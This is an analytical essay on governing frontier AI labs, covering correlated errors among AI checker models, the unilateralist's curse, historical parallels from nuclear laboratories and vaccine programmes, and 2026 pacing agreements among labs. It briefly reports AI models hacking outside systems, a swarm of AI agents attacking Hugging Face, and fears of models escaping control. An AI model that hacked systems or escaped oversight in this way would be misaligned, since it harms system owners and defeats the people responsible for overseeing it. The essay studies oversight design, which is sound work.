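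### How similar the mistakes are

Labs often use AI models to check other models, so the checking models' errors matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that merging the leading labs would reduce diversity less than the number of labs implies.

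Adding checkers may not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

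effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. The test counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

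Human reviewers appear to vary more in their errors than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A project that replaced its human reviewers with copies of its own best model could lose much of this variety.

Using models from different developers is only a partial solution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim as

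p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Among 15 models, pairing different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the models' internal signals it rose slightly. The checkers' own accuracy mattered more than their origin. A merged project could therefore make up for some lost diversity if it produced better checkers.

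Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to reveal some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked a checker whether one number was larger than another, and separately whether it was smaller. A checker that answered yes to both had to be wrong about one. This method can't detect a checker that is consistently wrong.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who care only about the common good may still release dangerous models too often if each can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action. The estimate equals the true value, V, plus a random error. If the action is harmful, V is negative, and the chance that at least one person thinks it is beneficial is

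1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(−V) is the chance that one person's error is too small to make the action look good.

With V at −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, one developer would release the harmful model 16 percent of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one releases it is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the landowner Thomas Austin, one of many people who could have brought rabbits to Australia. He imported a dozen or two in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

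A merger would reduce the number of people who could make such a decision. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting one member of a group decide, such as the tallest, removes the group's bias towards acting without protecting against that person's own mistakes. A majority vote is better. If the five developers followed one and their errors were independent, they would release the harmful model only about 3 percent of the time. A project with one dominant director would therefore get only part of the benefit.

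The curse also works in reverse when anyone can veto an action. If three checking teams each wrongly objected to 20 percent of safe models, and their objections were independent, together they would block 49 percent of safe models. That may be acceptable if it avoids a catastrophe, but managers would be tempted to take the vetoes away.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against deferring to the group. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. But they say people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* puts more weight on the historical record. Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that rational people can largely avoid the problem by allowing for the chance that they are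 wrong, but labs under competitive pressure are unlikely to be so cautious.

Ellsberg's case is a better argument for letting many people raise an alarm than for letting many labs release models. The public can examine a leaked document and decide the leaker was wrong, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it.

### What a second weapons laboratory achieved

The United States had only one nuclear weapons laboratory, Los Alamos, until 1952, when it opened a competitor at Livermore, California. The physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was not doing enough to develop a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission was at first reluctant to open a second laboratory. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) notes that the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, changed his mind partly because young physicists from Berkeley could staff an existing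 site.

The new laboratory was also meant to reduce groupthink and blind spots among designers, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Livermore had instructions to try different designs, and its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954. In 1956 Teller promised the Navy a one-megaton warhead less than a tenth the size of any existing one. The Navy deployed Livermore's small W47 on submarine missiles in 1960, according to Bartman's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2023). The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War.

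This rivalry clearly improved output, but its effect on safety is less certain. Sybil Francis's thesis, *Warhead politics*, lists military demand first among the forces that shaped the laboratories' work, and the armed forces mainly wanted smaller and more powerful warheads. The W47 was so compact that it needed an unusual safety device, a wire in its core that a motor would pull out before use. Engineers later found that the wire could jam, which might have left many of the warheads useless.

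The National Academies credit competition with helping to produce safer detonators and explosives that are much harder to set off by accident in the later Cold War. But the armed forces adopted improvements slowly. In the 1970s Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, introduced a system to stop fires and electrical faults from arming a weapon, but around 1990 only about half of the stockpile had it.

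The second laboratory was more obviously useful for finding mistakes. Livermore was developing an X-ray laser to be powered by a nuclear explosion, and Los Alamos showed that it was not feasible. Such reviews became more important after the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, because designers could no longer find out directly whether they were right. In 1996 and 1997, teams from the two laboratories independently reassessed the W76 warhead. Since 2003, the law has required teams with members from several laboratories to challenge each annual assessment of the weapons.

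Bartman reports that the laboratories keep their simulation programs separate so that they can compare results. The National Academies describe concerns that sharing the programs and exchanging staff could erode this independence. They also found that a later design competition lost some of its value because the rivals could not criticise each other's ideas before presenting their final designs.

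Both laboratories belong to the same government programme, so a joint AI project could also have independent teams. The project would have to give them separate staff, tools and budgets, which officials might see as the kind of duplication a merger was supposed to end.

### When the builder is also the regulator

Independent technical teams would be less useful if their superiors could ignore them. The Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because a 1954 law made it responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the rest, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners.

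In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who studied the health effects of radiation at Livermore, argued that the Atomic Energy Commission's exposure limits were far too loose. The commission disputed their findings, and the laboratory cut Tamplin's staff. In 1972 several of the commission's own experts publicly doubted that emergency cooling systems would work in a serious reactor accident. The official who controlled much of the safety research money was also in charge of developing new reactors.

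Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave civilian regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to another agency that later became part of the Energy Department. But after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

It also left the weapons plants largely responsible for their own safety. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium bomb cores, and its operator later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. A secret AI project would be more like these plants than a civilian power station, so a regulator for commercial AI would not be enough.

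An outside regulator for a merged project would struggle to find experts, since most would already work for the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests staffing her proposed oversight board from independent research groups such as METR and from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The board would also need its own access to the models, because otherwise it would have to trust the people it was supposed to check.

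### Who could stop a training run

In an ordinary government programme, the director or the president could halt a training run, but an engineer could only ask them to. Hastings-Woodhouse's design lets employees trigger a pause themselves. She also considers a weaker rule, under which staff could request a pause and internal reviewers would have to respond quickly. This would make sabotage harder but might be too slow if a model was about to escape.

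Hastings-Woodhouse models her expert panel for non-emergency objections on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure that uses three reviewers, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. The law might not protect employees who appealed to such a panel, and she notes that the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints has called this question "untested". Existing law does protect government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an engineer who fears a model's future behaviour may be unable to prove such a danger. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

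Employees could resign, but after a merger they would have no rival American lab to join. They would also remain bound by secrecy. Joseph Rotblat was allowed to leave Los Alamos on condition that he did not discuss his reasons with his colleagues. Even unclassified work could be hard to publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without the agency's approval, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

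Warnings inside the project might not reach the person who could act on them. In July 1945 about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. They sent it through official channels, and it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. A joint AI project could avoid this by letting staff take warnings directly to its board and to members of Congress with security clearances.

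### What Operation Warp Speed kept separate

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 with a single goal and several competing suppliers. Officials chose three vaccine technologies and supported two candidates for each, so that one scientific mistake could not ruin the whole programme.

| Technology | Companies | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
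| Messenger RNA | Moderna; Pfizer and BioNTech | Both authorised in December 2020 |
| Harmless virus as carrier | Johnson & Johnson; AstraZeneca | The first authorised in February 2021 and later restricted because of rare blood clots; the second never authorised |
| Protein | Novavax; Sanofi and GSK | The first authorised in July 2022; the second never authorised |

If officials had backed only the protein vaccines, which used the most established of the three technologies, Americans would have waited much longer for a vaccine. The government also paid for factories before it knew which vaccines worked. Pfizer took no government money for development, but it had a large advance order. These payments let companies manufacture early without skipping the trials.

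The Food and Drug Administration, not the programme, still had to approve the programme's products. In October 2020 the agency asked for about two months of safety data after the final dose, despite objections from the White House. This made approval before the November election very unlikely.

An AI project could copy the common tests, the separate approval body and the support for several approaches. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each promising line of alignment research, because nobody knows which will succeed. Funding several teams to build frontier models would be more dangerous, because a failed model might escape and harm everyone, while a failed vaccine harms at most the people who receive it. The project could instead build one frontier model at a time and have several teams, using different methods, try to show that it is unsafe.

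## Coordination that leaves the labs separate

Separate labs already have the separate teams that could help a single project catch many errors. If the labs also agreed to slow down and let outsiders verify it, they might get much of the safety that people expect from a merger. In Gan's model, a common rule on speed cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent while three labs stayed independent. The leading American labs took some steps towards such a rule in 2026.

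### From a staff petition to a White House accord

The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of 28 July wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, in case the world needed them, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement did not ask any lab to slow down. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to word the statement.

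Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs should start slowing down now. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and he feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to control the results. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

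He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

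In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down.

OpenAI disclosed its joint safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind three days after the essay. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks had begun before the essay. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea of a standards body to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had suggested one like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The labs at first wanted federal oversight, but by late September they were planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI,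 according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

Dropping the oversight matters because a lab that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave. FINRA is private, but US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it, and a federal commission supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business.

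On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. The signatories accepted four layers of control:

| Who acts | What they should do |
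|---|---|
| The developers | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems |
| A separate internal team | Check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| An outside auditor | Assess the controls independently |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of them and see that the company acts |

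The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties, although its text leaves room for later laws. Trump, who has resisted new safety rules, called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

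None of the four layers limits how fast a lab may advance, and they all depend on managers who listen to warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those executives might also have ignored an auditor who had no power over them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both discussed the speed of AI development again on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human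 abilities improved. Altman and Brockman also said competition helps prevent a concentration of power. This is an argument against a merger, but it also serves OpenAI's interests.

The same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, restrict the use of AI to improve AI, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Anthropic immediately adopted weaker versions of some of these rules.

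### What to limit, and how to measure it

A pacing agreement could limit the time between steps, the abilities of models, or the computing power that labs use to train them.

Anthropic has chosen time. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The effect depends on how useful the new model is. If it makes research k times as fast as the old model did, a wait of w days delays the next model by

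w × (1 − 1/k) days,

because the lab works at its old speed in the meantime. If the new model makes research 50 percent faster, Anthropic's wait costs it less than 5 days, and the proposed legal wait would cost 20 to 30. If research became ten times faster, the delays would be about 13 days and 54 to 81 days. The rule would therefore slow labs most when AI was doing most of the research, which is when Amodei is most worried. But someone would have to decide what counts as a new model, since a lab could improve an old one a little every week.

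OpenAI would limit ability, which is closer to the danger but harder to measure. It suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

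A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means a better model. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but labs would have to use the same text, which none of the models had seen in training. Later training can also make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its perplexity, so a lab could stay within the limit and still build something more dangerous. OpenAI has not said where the thresholds should be or how a lab would pass the first safety check, which it wants to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

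Computing power is the easiest to count, because large clusters are hard to hide and chipmakers know who buys their chips. But a fixed limit would weaken over time, as better training methods made it possible to build more capable models with the same computing power.

### Who checks, and what happens to a cheat

Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verification. Staff from an organisation such as METR would work inside a lab, check whether it kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. They could see whether engineers had started a forbidden training run, which a test of a released model would not reveal. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators on these terms.

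The arrangement copies bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. Those officials have legal powers that METR lacks, but even they can grow too close to the people they watch. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. An AI evaluator whose access depended on a lab's goodwill would have more reason to avoid challenging the lab. Evaluators could also miss work that a lab did elsewhere, such as on a partner's cluster.

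If a voluntary pact has no penalties, the main punishment for cheating is that everyone else starts racing again. A small invented example illustrates when this is enough. Each lab gains 3 a month while all of them keep the pact. A lab that secretly cheats gains 5 a month until the others notice, after which the pact collapses and each gains 1. Let δ be the chance that the contest is still undecided a month later. If cheating goes unnoticed for T months, keeping the pact is better when

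δ^T ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5.

If the contest has a 5 percent chance of ending each month, δ is 0.95 and evaluators have 13 months to catch a cheat. If the chance is 20 percent, they have three months. A voluntary pact is therefore most fragile when AGI seems close, because a lab that expects to win soon has little to fear from retaliation. This example leaves out the prize for winning, which would make cheating more attractive.

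Labs have broken less demanding promises under less pressure. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to give research on controlling superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team doing that research the next year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

Labs outside the pact are a further problem. If the members halve their pace, an outsider that is four months behind and keeps its own pace will catch up in eight months. Members could ask Nvidia to stop selling chips to the outsider, but that would look like a boycott, which antitrust law treats harshly. The pact itself is legally risky, as *Buist v. Anthropic* shows.

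### What state backing would add

A state could make the limits apply to every lab in its territory, including new ones. It could fine a lab that broke them, halt its training runs or take away its licence, so compliant labs would not have to punish it by racing. It could also give evaluators a legal right to enter labs, protect them from dismissal, and remove much of the antitrust risk.

In the invented example, suppose a lab caught cheating also had to pay a fine. Without the fine, cheating would be worth about 4.8 points more than keeping the pact, if the contest had a 20 percent chance of ending each month and detection took six months.

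The contest would still be undecided after six months only 26 percent of the time, so the fine would have to be about 18, equal to six months of an honest lab's gains. A government could impose a fine that large, but a trade body that members can leave could not.

State enforcement has its own weaknesses. A government that wants to win the race may set loose limits or none, and Trump has so far preferred to let labs police themselves. Officials who could halt any training run could also use that power against a lab that displeased them, as the Pentagon used its contracts against Anthropic. Established labs might shape the rules to keep out newcomers.

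To guard against weak federal rules, Amodei would let states go further in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even when they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both ideas but doubts the strategy behind them, in which Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices. He thinks this also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. If he is right, enforcing the best current practice on every lab would still leave a serious danger.

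### Bostrom's alternative to nationalisation

Government limits would still leave private owners with most of the profits and much of the control. Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, of which AGI Corp is one version, addresses part of this problem by opening ownership to investors worldwide. The labs could stay separate and develop AGI under government safety rules.

Bostrom prefers this to nationalisation partly because company law and stock markets already exist, whereas a government would have to design a national AGI project quickly and might get it wrong. A national project would also leave foreigners dependent on one government's goodwill, while foreign shareholders in a company would have a legal claim to some of the gains.

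The race model shows roughly how much foreign shareholding could reduce racing. In the earlier example, a foreign lab that was 0.3 behind and had an enmity of 0.8 limited the leader's safety to 0.375. If shares in the leader lowered that enmity to 0.6, the limit would rise to 0.5. The domestic labs would still need a pacing rule, or competition between them would keep safety below 0.5.

Foreign governments might not trust the shares. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Washington could do the same to Chinese holdings in a crisis, when they would matter most. It could also break its promise not to nationalise. Wide ownership also brings little control, as Anthropic's public offering shows.

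Investors might also resist a slowdown. The little evidence so far is mildly encouraging. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period and delay. But that is only one morning of trading, and a six-week delay costs far less than gaining the year or two Amodei hopes for.

### Four arrangements compared

| Effect on | Voluntary pact | State-enforced limits | Compulsory sharing | Merger |
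|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing at home | Eases it while labs trust each other, but any of them can leave | Reduces it if officials can detect cheating, because breaking the limit no longer pays | May worsen it, because labs with the same knowledge are closely matched | Ends it between companies, though teams may still compete |
| Knowledge | Spreads warnings and tests; labs keep their valuable methods | Informs officials more than rivals | Spreads written findings well and practical skill badly | Spreads nearly everything inside the project and perhaps little outside it |
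| Security | Changes little, because each lab still pays for its own defences | Improves it if licences require strong defences | Weakens it if labs share weights or methods, because thieves have more targets | Could be strongest in the end, but one theft could take everything |
| Control | Leaves it with a few executives | Divides it between executives and officials | Leaves it mostly unchanged, though officials see more | Concentrates it in one director and the president |
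| Catching errors | Adds outside evaluators, who cannot stop a lab | Lets evaluators' findings stop a lab, and keeps several teams looking | Stops labs from repeating known mistakes | Allows checks before every release, but staff may share blind spots |

A government could also combine these arrangements by enforcing speed limits and making labs warn each other of dangerous behaviour, without making them share training methods or weights. This would achieve much of the reduction in domestic racing that a merger promises and spread most of the useful safety knowledge, while leaving competitors in place to expose abuses and mistakes. It would do no more than a merger to restrain China.

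Coordination among separate labs depends on measurement. If evaluators could not tell how capable a model was, or whether a lab was secretly using it to build the next one, each lab would suspect the others and have reason to cheat first. The director of a merged project would have the same trouble measuring these things, but could slow down without having to prove it to a domestic rival.
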